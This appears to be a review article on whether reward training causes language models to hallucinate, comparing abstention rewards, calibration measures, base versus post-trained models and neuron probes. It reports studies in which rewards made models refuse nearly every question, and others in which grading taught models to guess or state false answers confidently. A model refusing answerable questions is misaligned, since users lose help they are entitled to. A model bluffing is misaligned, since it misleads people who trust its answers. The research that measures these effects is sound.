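| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

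Before training, Qwen abstained on about a third of the questions. After training with binary grading, it abstained on none, and its false answers rose from 44.5% to 63%. This is good evidence that binary grading can make a model guess. Che and colleagues cite a similar decline in refusals reported by Song, Shi and Zhao, who called the harm from such training a "hallucination tax".

But both models also stopped abstaining after supervised fine-tuning, and they gave more false answers than after binary grading. Every training example contained an answer, and the models learned without any reward to always give one.

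The Llama results pose another problem for the reward account. Binary grading stopped the model from abstaining, but its false answers fell from 55.3% to 43.7% of all questions because it got many more right. Accuracy rose by 17.6 points, of which at most 6 can have come from questions it used to abstain on. Accuracy also rose from 55.8% to 66% on biomedical questions, which were not part of the training. The model had probably become better at producing facts it already knew, though some of the gain could come from giving answers in a form the grader accepts more readily.

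The last row of the table shows the method that Gao and colleagues propose. An abstention scores −1 if any of the sampled answers in its group is right and +1 if none is. In the first stage of training, half the questions use this rule and half use binary grading. In the second stage, all the questions use this rule.

When Gao and colleagues used only binary grading in the first stage, the second stage had almost no effect on abstention. Llama finished with 55.5% right, 44.5% wrong and no abstentions, even though the second stage gave full reward for abstaining on questions it couldn't answer. The model no longer produced any abstentions for the algorithm to reinforce. Someone who knew only the final reward would expect this model to abstain often.

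### Models that learn to abstain from everything

Rewards can also make a model abstain too often. Gao and colleagues found that under the three-way reward, Llama's abstentions rose quickly early in training while its accuracy fell. With batches of 64 questions, it soon abstained on everything. Most of the groups that affected whether the model learned to abstain contained only errors and abstentions, as in the last row of the GRPO table, and such groups always reinforce abstaining. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, all the scores are equal and learning stops.

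Even a small reward for refusing can lead a model to refuse almost every question. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search Wikipedia and answer questions. A right answer scored 1, a wrong one 0 and a refusal 0.05, so refusing had the higher expected score only when the chance of being right was below 5%. The trained model refused 99.9% of questions. With no credit for refusing, the same model got 49% right.

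GRPO's normalisation probably explains much of this. Early in training, the model would have failed at most searches, so many groups would have contained only errors and refusals. In a group where three errors score 0 and one refusal scores 0.05, the refusal gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it had scored 1.

Zhang and colleagues also started from a copy that had first learned to search by imitating 5,000 examples from a stronger model. With a score of 0.8 for refusing, a model trying to get the highest score would answer only when it was at least 80% likely to be right. This copy refused 44% of questions and was right on 75% of those it answered, so it apparently refused too little, whereas the other copy refused far more than its reward justified. The proof about binary grading assumes a test-taker that maximises its score, and training on a score doesn't reliably produce one.

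Che and colleagues studied how a model can stop answering questions it knows. Suppose the probability that it answers is $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$, where $v$ is a number that training can change. Let $m$ be the average score for answering the question, $v_0$ the value of $v$ before training and $\beta$ the strength of the KL penalty. Training then changes $v$ in proportion to

$$\sigma'(v)\,[\,m - \beta(v-v_0)\,], \qquad \sigma'(v)=\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v)).$$

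When the model answers only 0.01% of the time, $\sigma'(v)$ is about 0.0001. This factor multiplies both the reward and the penalty meant to keep the model near its starting point, so both become very small. If every question had its own $v$, the model would still learn to answer the easy ones. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all questions, so repeated losses on hard questions can also lower $v$ for easy ones.

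Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions for which answering everything would lose points. On 500 new easy questions, the model's median probability of answering fell from 100% to under 1% within ten updates in all three training runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In matching runs without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%.

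In that control, training on hard questions made the model stop answering easy ones. For binary grading to make a model guess birthdays, as the reward account claims, the habit of answering must spread the other way, from answerable questions to unanswerable ones. That seems equally possible. The set-up was artificial, though. Che and colleagues made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first token, and deliberately used a training mixture that should cause a collapse. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the collapse lasted about 6,000 updates before the model began answering many of the questions again.

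They instead recommend training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, then having the software withhold low-confidence answers after training.

### Fewer false answers with the same knowledge

A drop in false answers could mean that a model has learned more facts, abstains more, or both. Researchers can separate these effects by testing the model twice, first allowing it to abstain and then telling it to give its best guess. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) did this for Qwen3-8B in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*.

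In one experiment, a response scored 1 if it contradicted none of the retrieved web documents and 0 if it contradicted any. This reward is binary, but it differs from the binary grading that causes hallucination according to the reward account, because "I don't know" scores 1. On PopQA, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of questions, and abstentions rose to 55.2%. When the model had to guess, its accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% afterwards. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, wrong answers fell from 50% to 28.3%, while accuracy when the model had to guess went from 48.2% to 48.8%.

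So the model gave far fewer false answers without knowing noticeably more. It also abstained mostly on questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly. We calculate from the PopQA figures that when the model could abstain, right answers fell by only about 2 percentage points, while wrong answers fell by 44.

The reward alone doesn't explain this good judgement. Abstaining always scores 1 and an answer can never score more, so a model could get full marks by never answering. The KL penalty helps to prevent that. For a fixed question, the policy with the best balance of reward $r(y)$ and penalty is

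$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability of response $y$ before training. Right answers and abstentions have the same reward, so they keep their original ratio while errors become rarer. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time, wrong 60% and abstains 10%. If training removes the errors completely, it will be right 75% of the time and abstain 25%. On a question it always gets wrong, it will only abstain. In practice, Chen and colleagues also stopped training early if performance on other tasks dropped too far, and they found that a weak KL penalty led to short, uninformative responses.

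He and colleagues' training for confidence targets also barely changed forced accuracy. Over all test questions, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 57.4% after this training and 58.2% after training with binary grading. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 64.1% and 64.0%, respectively.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

A reward can also leave the model answering every question but make it state how confident it is. Damani and colleagues proposed such a method in 2025, called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

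$$y - (c-y)^2.$$

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, while claiming 100% earns only 0.20. Binary grading would give 0.60 in both cases. In general, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability of being right, $q$, and that reward is $q^2$. The model can therefore earn more by giving answers that are more likely to be right, but not by exaggerating its confidence. Without the first term, $y$, it could get a perfect score by giving answers it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

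A model trained this way might still reply "3 July" when asked for an unfamiliar birthday, but with a stated confidence of 1%. The false date would hardly count as a hallucination, since the model would not be presenting it as fact.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares RLCR with binary grading and with the paper's own method, CSR. CSR gives extra reward to right answers that agree with the rest of the group and to wrong answers that disagree with it. Binary grading gives every wrong answer the same score, so it doesn't discourage a model from repeating the same wrong answer. The table shows the average calibration error on four question sets. Calibration error is the typical gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, where 0 is perfect.

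| Model | Before training | Binary grading | RLCR | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.163 | 0.108 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.199 | 0.111 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.184 | 0.130 |

Binary grading barely changed calibration in these runs. That counts against Vempala's claim that this kind of post-training destroys calibration, at least for models like these. However, the starting models were already poorly calibrated in some cases. The comparison with RLCR is less reliable because Yu and colleagues used the model's stated confidence for RLCR and the agreement between repeated answers for the other columns.

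He and colleagues also compared binary grading with RLCR, a reward designed to produce honest confidence, by measuring how far accuracy fell short of the requested confidence. RLCR did better with the 30-billion-parameter model, where the average shortfall was 2.5 percentage points, compared with 4.5 under binary grading. It did worse with the 4-billion-parameter model, where the shortfall was 9 points, compared with 4.9.

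### Preference training and confident wording

In preference training, developers often train a reward model to predict which responses people will prefer, then train the chatbot to get high scores from it. If the reward model favours confident wording, the chatbot may learn to bluff. Pan and colleagues state that training on human feedback teaches models to bluff, but their experiments don't test this.

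A good test would change only the wording of each answer. Researchers could write a confident version and a hedged one, score both with the reward model, and compare the score gap for right answers with the gap for wrong ones. A reward model can reasonably score "Paris" above "I think it's Paris" when the answer is Paris, but it would be biased toward confidence if the gap were just as large for wrong answers. Researchers could then train one copy of a chatbot with this reward model and another with a version that lacks this bias, and count each copy's false answers.

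Chen and colleagues ran a looser version of the second step, training Qwen3-8B to earn high scores from a language model that judged overall response quality. The share of false claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%, while the share of wrong answers to short questions fell from 60.6% to 58.4%. Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern, with changes of about 2 points or less.

In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1, on what Chen and colleagues describe as a scale from 0 to 10. They think the judge's scores depended more on detail than on accuracy. Optimising for such a judge can therefore increase false claims, but confident wording isn't necessarily the cause, because a model that adds more details has more chances to get one wrong.

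Preferences can also favour accuracy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. When Chen and colleagues used the more factual response in each pair as the preferred one, the share of claims in long answers that were false fell from 61.9% to 53.4%.

Gao and colleagues tested a form of DPO designed to encourage models to abstain when appropriate. It lowered Llama's wrong answers on Natural Questions from 55.3% to 40.6%. For Qwen on TriviaQA, however, abstentions fell from 17% to 1.7%, and wrong answers rose from 33.3% to 56.6%. Whether preference training causes hallucinations therefore depends on what the preferences reward and how well the trained behavior generalizes across models and question sources.

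### Why a cure does not show the cause

A new reward, like a penalty stated in the prompt, can have the same effect on models that guess for different reasons. Rewarding abstention might teach a model to say "I don't know" whether it learned to guess from binary grading, learned to guess from example conversations, or was a base model that was only continuing text. The result would show that the new reward works, but not why each model used to guess.

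The same problem applies to Chen and colleagues' results. After training, their model still couldn't correctly answer about 80% of the PopQA questions when it had to guess. Its knowledge gaps were as large as before, but it had stopped giving false answers in many of those cases. Missing knowledge can explain why those answers were wrong, even though a change in reward removed them.

Gekhman and colleagues also reduced hallucination, but without any reward, by fine-tuning a model on "I don't know" answers. A successful fix therefore doesn't identify the cause. If it did, this result would show that imitation was the cause, while the result from Chen and colleagues would show that reward was.

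Experiments that produce guessing are better evidence about its causes than experiments that remove it. In the clearest example, Gao and colleagues' Qwen run, the model often abstained before training with binary grading and never did afterwards, which shows that this reward can cause guessing. But supervised fine-tuning had the same effect on the same model, so we can't assume that a company's model guesses because of reward. The Qwen model had also already been through its developer's post-training, which may have affected how easily it learned to guess.

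The studies vary in how well they rule out other explanations:

| Study | Comparison | Repeated training runs | Accuracy when forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | Four scores for abstaining, plus untrained models | One result per setting | Given only for untrained models |
| Gao and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning and several rewards | One result per setting | Not given separately |
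| Chen and colleagues | Three rewards, SFT and DPO | One result per setting | Almost unchanged on PopQA and GPQA |
| Che and colleagues | Matching runs without reward from hard questions | Three at 1.5 billion parameters, one at 7 billion | 94–97% on easy questions |
| He and colleagues | Binary grading and several other rewards | One result per setting | Similar to binary grading |

Repeated runs matter because training can be unstable. Che and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model almost never answered after 6,000 updates, but after 8,000 it answered many questions again. Pan and colleagues used a single random seed for each result. Their adjustment to the three-way reward gave better abstention scores on 17 of 31 datasets. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, chance alone would produce a result at least this good about a third of the time. A control run with random rewards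 would also help separate the effect of the reward's content from the effect of further training of any kind.

None of these designs is enough to show that reward made a particular commercial model guess. Researchers would need a copy of the model from before the developer's reinforcement learning, and would have to repeat that training with the same data, changing only the scoring. Few people outside the company could do this, because it requires both the earlier copy and the details of the original reward.

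## Comparing models before and after post-training

Outsiders can't rerun a company's reinforcement learning, but several developers publish both the base and post-trained versions of their open models. Researchers ask both versions the same questions and attribute the difference in their answers to post-training.

Comparing a model before and after post-training is much cheaper than training one, and it works on models that people use. But the developer, not the researcher, chose what to change between the two versions. Post-training usually combines example conversations, preference comparisons, rewards and a chat format, so a difference between the versions shows only that some part of post-training had an effect.

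Most of these studies measure confidence instead of counting false answers, on the reasoning that a model which has learned to bluff should assign high probabilities to answers it has no basis for.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

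$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident in 60 of its answers and gets 48 of those right, which is 80%. It is 60% confident in the other 40 and gets 24 right, which is 60%. Its ECE is $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.06$, so its confidence is off by 6 percentage points on average.

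A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, another model might also get 72 of the 100 questions right but be 72% confident in every answer, which would give it an ECE of zero.

The result also depends on what counts as confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes token probabilities, confidence stated in words, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. A model can be well calibrated by one of these measures and badly by another. Users normally see only the text, so a wrong date can look equally certain whether a base model gave it 30% probability or a tuned model gave it 95%.

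### Exam questions with four options

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 made the before-and-after comparison well known. Its plots showed that the base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and that post-training made the match worse. OpenAI didn't release the versions in between, so outsiders couldn't find out which stage caused the change. Later reports mostly omitted calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OLMo 3, and found no calibration results in any of them.

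Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison on six pairs of open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They used MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions from 57 subjects, and took the probability of each option letter as the model's confidence. They also tested the post-trained models with and without the chat template, the markers that label text as the user's or the assistant's. The table gives averages over the six pairs.

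| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Post-trained, no chat template | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Post-trained, with chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that tuning raised ECE by 13.1% on average. They mean percentage points, since the error more than tripled. The chat template added another 2.7 points. The increases varied widely between models. ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.080 for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 0.062 to 0.384 for Gemma 3 4B.

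The same researchers showed the post-trained models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either as the model's own response or in the user's message. The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own, by 16 percentage points when confidence was measured as the probability of replying "true", and by 27 points on a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". So some of a chat model's overconfidence depends on whether the prompt presents the answer as the model's or the user's.

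### Why next-word prediction favours calibration

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, studied open-ended questions, which have no option letters to read probabilities from. They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group's meaning matched the reference answer. In more than 650 experiments with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, while post-trained models were often overconfident.

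Pretraining may explain why the base models are calibrated. Suppose a model gives its top answer 70% probability on a group of questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. If it lowered the 70% to 60% and raised the probabilities of the other answers proportionally, its average penalty $-\log p$ would fall by about 0.02 per question. Pretraining should already have made an adjustment this simple. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce its average penalty. The claim that real training reaches this point is a conjecture with partial support.

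The model can make the adjustment only if it can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely each meaning is. That is plausible when the question asks for a capital city, but not when it requires a long calculation. Base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step about maths. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but it was only slightly more common than the next one.

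Calibration here also means agreement with the training text, which may be wrong, so Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect models to be calibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

A reward for correct answers does not push a model towards calibration. Suppose the odds are 60 to 40 that someone was born in June rather than July. A calibrated model that samples its answers at those odds is right $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time. A model that always answers June is right 60% of the time, so it scores higher under binary grading. Because its samples all agree, its measured confidence is 100%, which is 40 points above its accuracy. Switching from the first model to the second therefore raises expected calibration error (ECE) from 0 to 0.4, while false answers fall from 48% to 40%. A rise in ECE after post-training does not necessarily mean that the model hallucinates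 more.

Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral-7B-v0.1. The base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version that also had preference training with DPO. Taken alone, this fits the reward account well, because calibration worsened only after preference training.

### Overconfidence after imitation alone

Other experiments found overconfidence after supervised fine-tuning without preference training. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) fine-tuned Llama, Gemma and Mistral base models on the supervised part of the Tülu 3 training data, a public collection of example responses. The models' calibration on MMLU got worse. A follow-up by Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, reports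 detailed figures, using two translated versions of MMLU and a second training set, OpenHermes.

| Model | Test | ECE, base | ECE, OpenHermes | ECE, Tülu 3 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | GlobalMMLU | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.185 |
| Mistral-7B | GlobalMMLU | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.066 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GlobalMMLU | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.073 |
| Gemma2-2B | MMLU-ProX | 0.040 | 0.171 | 0.100 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU-ProX | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.129 |
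| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-ProX | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.163 |

Expected calibration error rose in ten of the twelve cases. It fell in the two that tested Mistral on MMLU-ProX, which has up to ten options per question.

Label smoothing removed most of the increase in ECE on GlobalMMLU. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to give the example's next token 100% probability. Label smoothing lowers that target to slightly more than 90% and spreads the rest over the whole vocabulary. With it, ECE ended between 0.032 and 0.046 for every model and training set, and accuracy hardly changed. Both methods used the same examples, so the 100% targets seem to have caused much of the overconfidence.

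Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a related effect in a task that needs no facts. They asked models to choose between options at stated odds, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and repeated the request 200 times. They measured the total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change to match the requested odds. Averaged over five such tasks, the distance rose after post-training from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B-v0.3, from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. Mistral's developer publicly describes that model's post-training as supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning from human feedback.

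These results conflict with the simple account from Nakkiran and colleagues. If imitation without any reward can also make a model overconfident, then a post-trained model's greater confidence than its base version is not evidence that reward itself caused the difference. Reward could still have acted indirectly, through the choice of example responses, but testing that would require comparing examples from different sources.

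### Whether the studies measure different things

The studies that disagree about supervised fine-tuning also use different measures. Nakkiran and colleagues counted how often sampled answers agreed in meaning, while Huang, Lu and Zeng used the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options in exam questions.

In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' study, the choice of measure changed the size of the calibration error but not the direction of the effect of post-training. When they asked their six base models to state a percentage for each option, the average ECE was 0.39, compared with 0.06 from the option probabilities. Both errors increased after post-training.

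The choice of model may explain as much. Nakkiran and colleagues' evidence about supervised fine-tuning comes from a single Mistral-7B model, and Mistral-7B also had the smallest change in ECE in the table above. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang and colleagues followed a closely related series of Mistral models using the probability of the written answer. Supervised fine-tuning raised the number of wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.8 only from 1,341 to 1,473, out of 22,267 questions. So two quite different measures suggest a small effect for this base model. Jang and colleagues found a large effect for a later Mistral version, but in a task that required random choices.

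The choice of test questions also matters, because next-word training should make a model calibrated on material like its training data, and an exam is not much like a collection of example conversations. Xie, Liu and Yao (*Know When You're Wrong*, 2026) trained and tested on the same seven kinds of task. They started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained three copies on the same data. AUROC again measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

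| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning was clearly best for calibration, but the training included practice judging answers to these kinds of questions. The result doesn't show how well calibrated the model would be on unfamiliar kinds.

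Xie and colleagues conclude that rewards and preferences make confidence less reliable, although ECE fell in both runs. They attribute the fall to higher accuracy, which would narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence didn't change. Higher accuracy can't explain the result on TriviaQA, where DPO lowered accuracy slightly, from 54.2% to 53.3%, and ECE still fell from 0.255 to 0.172. Extra reward training therefore doesn't always make calibration worse, at least in a model that has already had plenty of it.

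### Open models stage by stage

The Allen Institute for AI has released every post-training stage of two of its models, Tülu 3 and OLMo-2, which makes a closer comparison possible. Tülu 3 starts from Llama 3.1 8B and goes through supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and then reinforcement learning on answers that software can check. OLMo-2, a fully open model, goes through the same sequence.

*The Alignment Paradox* reports how Tülu 3 answered 22,267 factual questions at different stages of training, using greedy decoding. An answer again counts as confident if its average token probability is at least 0.95. Jang and colleagues measured how far OLMo-2 deviated from the requested odds.

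| Stage | Tülu 3: confident and right | Tülu 3: confident and wrong | OLMo-2: distance from requested odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.28% | 0.236 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.16% | 0.321 |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.83% | 0.442 |

Confident errors increased at every stage in both models. In Tülu 3, supervised fine-tuning quadrupled them, the largest proportional increase, while DPO added the most in absolute terms. In OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning and DPO each contributed a little over 40% of the total increase. Training on demonstrations and training on preferences both seem to matter, and neither accounts for the whole increase.

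The Tülu 3 models also became confident about many more right answers. The share of confident answers that were wrong rose from 4% to 13%. This doesn't prove overconfidence, because a three-token answer that just meets the cutoff has an overall probability of about 0.86, so a calibrated model could get up to 14% of such answers wrong. Most confident answers will be above the cutoff, so some overconfidence is likely, but the number of confident errors exaggerates it. The exact multiples are also unreliable, because *The Alignment Paradox* gives 23, 38 and 63 confident errors for the same Llama base model in different places.

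The last increase in OLMo-2, from 0.411 to 0.442, may be partly due to chance. When Jang and colleagues repeated their tests of other models with a second random seed, one average changed by 0.04.

Each stage also starts from the previous stage's model, so any further training might narrow a model's answers. Jang and colleagues partly tested this with Qwen2.5-Coder, whose pretraining continued on trillions of non-instruction tokens. Qwen2.5-Coder's distance was 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the original base model and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned version, so more text prediction didn't narrow the answers. They had no matching control that gave a copy of the supervised model more supervised training instead of DPO.

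Another of their experiments comes close to that control. They scaled the change that supervised fine-tuning had made to OLMo-2's weights by different amounts and added it to the base model. At 125% of the original change, the distance was 0.410, almost the same as after DPO. Amplifying the effect of supervised fine-tuning therefore narrowed the answers about as much as adding preference training did. Scaling up the change may harm the model in other ways, but the match is a reason not to treat a narrow distribution as a sign of reward.

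A model whose answers barely vary may still have information about the odds. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose A or B at odds of 70 to 30, it chose A in all 200 calls, but it gave the right distribution when asked to write it down. The prompt supplied the odds in that test. On survey questions where the model had to supply the distribution itself, its descriptions were an average distance of 0.22 from the real responses, compared with 0.46 when it sampled answers in the voices of invented respondents. This suggests that a model that gives identical answers to a factual question could still express uncertainty if asked.

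### Imitating answers the model doesn't know

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that training a model to imitate example responses can itself teach it to make things up. Suppose an example gives someone's birthday. If the model has already learned the date, the example teaches it to recall that date, but otherwise the example teaches it to state a date it hasn't learned, and that habit can spread to other people's birthdays.

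The person who writes the examples can't easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has learned. Writing "I don't know" as the answer can also teach the model to withhold something it does know. Schulman saw reinforcement learning as a remedy, because a reward can depend on whether this particular model's answer was right. Reward therefore reduces hallucination in his argument but causes it in the reward account. Both can be true if the remedy only works when errors are penalized and developers often leave out that penalty.

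The closest test is a fine-tuning experiment by Gekhman and colleagues. Memorising facts it didn't already know made a model fail on questions it used to answer correctly. Schulman's argument predicts this, though some of the failures could have occurred because the training overwrote facts the model knew.

Xie and colleagues' supervised run also fits. For trivia and maths, they trained the model only on correct answers it had produced itself, so the examples couldn't require facts it didn't know. But they also found that fine-tuning on the published solutions to school maths problems lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%. Missing knowledge probably wasn't the problem here, so examples in an unfamiliar style can apparently lower accuracy even when they contain no new facts.

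The label-smoothing results point to another mechanism. Smoothing removed most of the overconfidence on one test even though the training examples still contained the unknown facts. These results concern how much probability a model puts on an answer when it has to choose one, while Schulman's argument explains why it might answer when it should abstain, so neither kind of evidence can replace the other.

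### Other differences between the two versions

The chat template is one of the easier differences to test, but the results conflict. In the exam study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the template accounted for about a sixth of the total increase in ECE. *The Alignment Paradox* also tried to isolate the template's effect by giving post-trained models the plain prompt used for the base models.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
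|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Huang and colleagues' counts don't support their conclusion that the changed weights cause most of the increase. With the plain prompt, about half of the increase remained for Mistral, a third for Qwen and 15% for LLaMA. The rest appeared only when they added the template.

Longer answers distort measures based on token probabilities. In the related Mistral series, confident errors at the 0.95 cutoff went from 186 in the base model to 13 after supervised fine-tuning and 655 after DPO. The fall to 13 may reflect longer answers rather than a benefit of supervised fine-tuning, because wrong answers also grew from about 3 tokens to 12. A full sentence can be worded in several ways without changing the answer, and each point where the wording can vary lowers the average token probability.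 Huang and colleagues therefore also measured the entropy of the first token, which fell at both stages. This measure avoids the effect of length, but a model that has learned to begin every answer with "The" will have a predictable first token whether or not it knows the fact.

When a model reasons step by step, the apparent effect of post-training on its confidence can depend on when confidence is measured. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it reasoned, but that its confidence after reasoning was the most useful for picking out reliable answers. A researcher who measured only once could therefore conclude either that reward had damaged the model's calibration or that it had made the model's confidence more informative.

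Base and post-trained models often need different prompts to answer at all, so some of the difference between them may come from the prompts. A change of wording alone can shift a model's answers. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) got better estimates of uncertainty by asking a question in six different wordings than by sampling six answers to one wording.

Researchers can control for format, length and wording, but not for training that the developer hasn't described. A base model's pretraining text may already include many example conversations, and a developer may not say how it chose the examples for fine-tuning. Researchers can't make the comparison for most commercial systems, because the companies don't release the base models.

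## Measurements and interventions inside the model

When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can record the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer, and change those numbers to see whether the answer changes. This could help where outputs are ambiguous. For example, a false birthday looks the same whether the model had no internal sign that it lacked the date or had a clear sign and gave a date anyway.

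### Probes and interventions

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer includes a feed-forward network with thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a number, called its activation, which controls how much that neuron adds to the layer's output.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. Researchers record the activations behind many answers, label each answer right or wrong, and fit a set of weights $\theta$ so that

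$$P(\text{wrong}) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x),$$

where $x$ is the list of activations and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If the probe predicts errors on new questions, the activations contain information about those errors. The classifier that ranked unspoken answers in *Inside-Out* was a probe.

An intervention changes activations while the model is running. For example, researchers can switch off some neurons by multiplying their activations by zero, then ask the same questions again. With greedy decoding and everything else held fixed, any difference in the answers comes from that change.

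A probe can pick out neurons that predict errors without causing them. For example, neurons that responded to obscure names would predict errors because models make more of them about obscure people, but switching those neurons off would not supply the missing facts.

A probe can also miss a cause of hallucination. A neuron that pushes the model to answer every question would be about equally active during right and wrong answers, so a probe trained to separate the two would give it little or no weight. Yet that neuron would contribute to every false answer given in place of "I don't know". If reward taught a model a general habit of answering, this kind of probe is poorly suited to finding it.

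Interventions have a different weakness. Damaging almost any part of a network can change its answers, so as a control, researchers also need to make the same change to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, preferably in the same layers.

### How the H-Neurons study chose its neurons

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that developed KARL, used both methods on six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model TriviaQA questions, ten times each, at temperature 1. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without declining. This filter removes most errors due to random sampling.

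They then measured how much each neuron contributed while the model was writing the words that contained the answer:

$$\text{CETT}_j = \frac{\lVert h_j \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the output of the layer's feed-forward network and $h_j$ is the part that comes from neuron $j$. If the whole output has length 10 and the neuron's part has length 0.5, the neuron scores 0.05.

Gao and colleagues trained the probe on these scores with an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to exactly zero and leaves only a few neurons. They called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons, short for hallucination-associated neurons. They set the penalty's strength partly by how well the model still answered TriviaQA questions with the chosen neurons suppressed, so the selection favoured neurons whose suppression did little harm on that test.

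The selected neurons made up at most 0.035% of a model's total. Gemma-3-4B had about 35 of them among some 348,000 neurons. On new TriviaQA answers, half of them right and half wrong, the probes were correct 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for probes built on random neurons. On biomedical questions, their accuracy was 66% to 76%. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap", accuracy ranged from 97% for Llama-3.3-70B to 43% for Llama-3.1-8B, which is worse than guessing.

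But the probes' training examples contained no abstentions. The probes learned to separate questions the model reliably gets right from questions it reliably gets wrong, which is close to the test Simhi and colleagues used to separate knowledge from ignorance. So the H-Neurons may track missing knowledge, or something that goes with it, such as an unusual name. The way these neurons were selected gives no particular reason to think they control whether a model guesses or abstains.

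Gao and colleagues nevertheless propose that H-Neurons drive "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request even when the result is false or unsafe. To test this, they multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured four behaviours: accepting a false premise, such as that cats have feathers; adopting false claims from a supplied text; abandoning a correct answer when the user objects; and complying with harmful requests.

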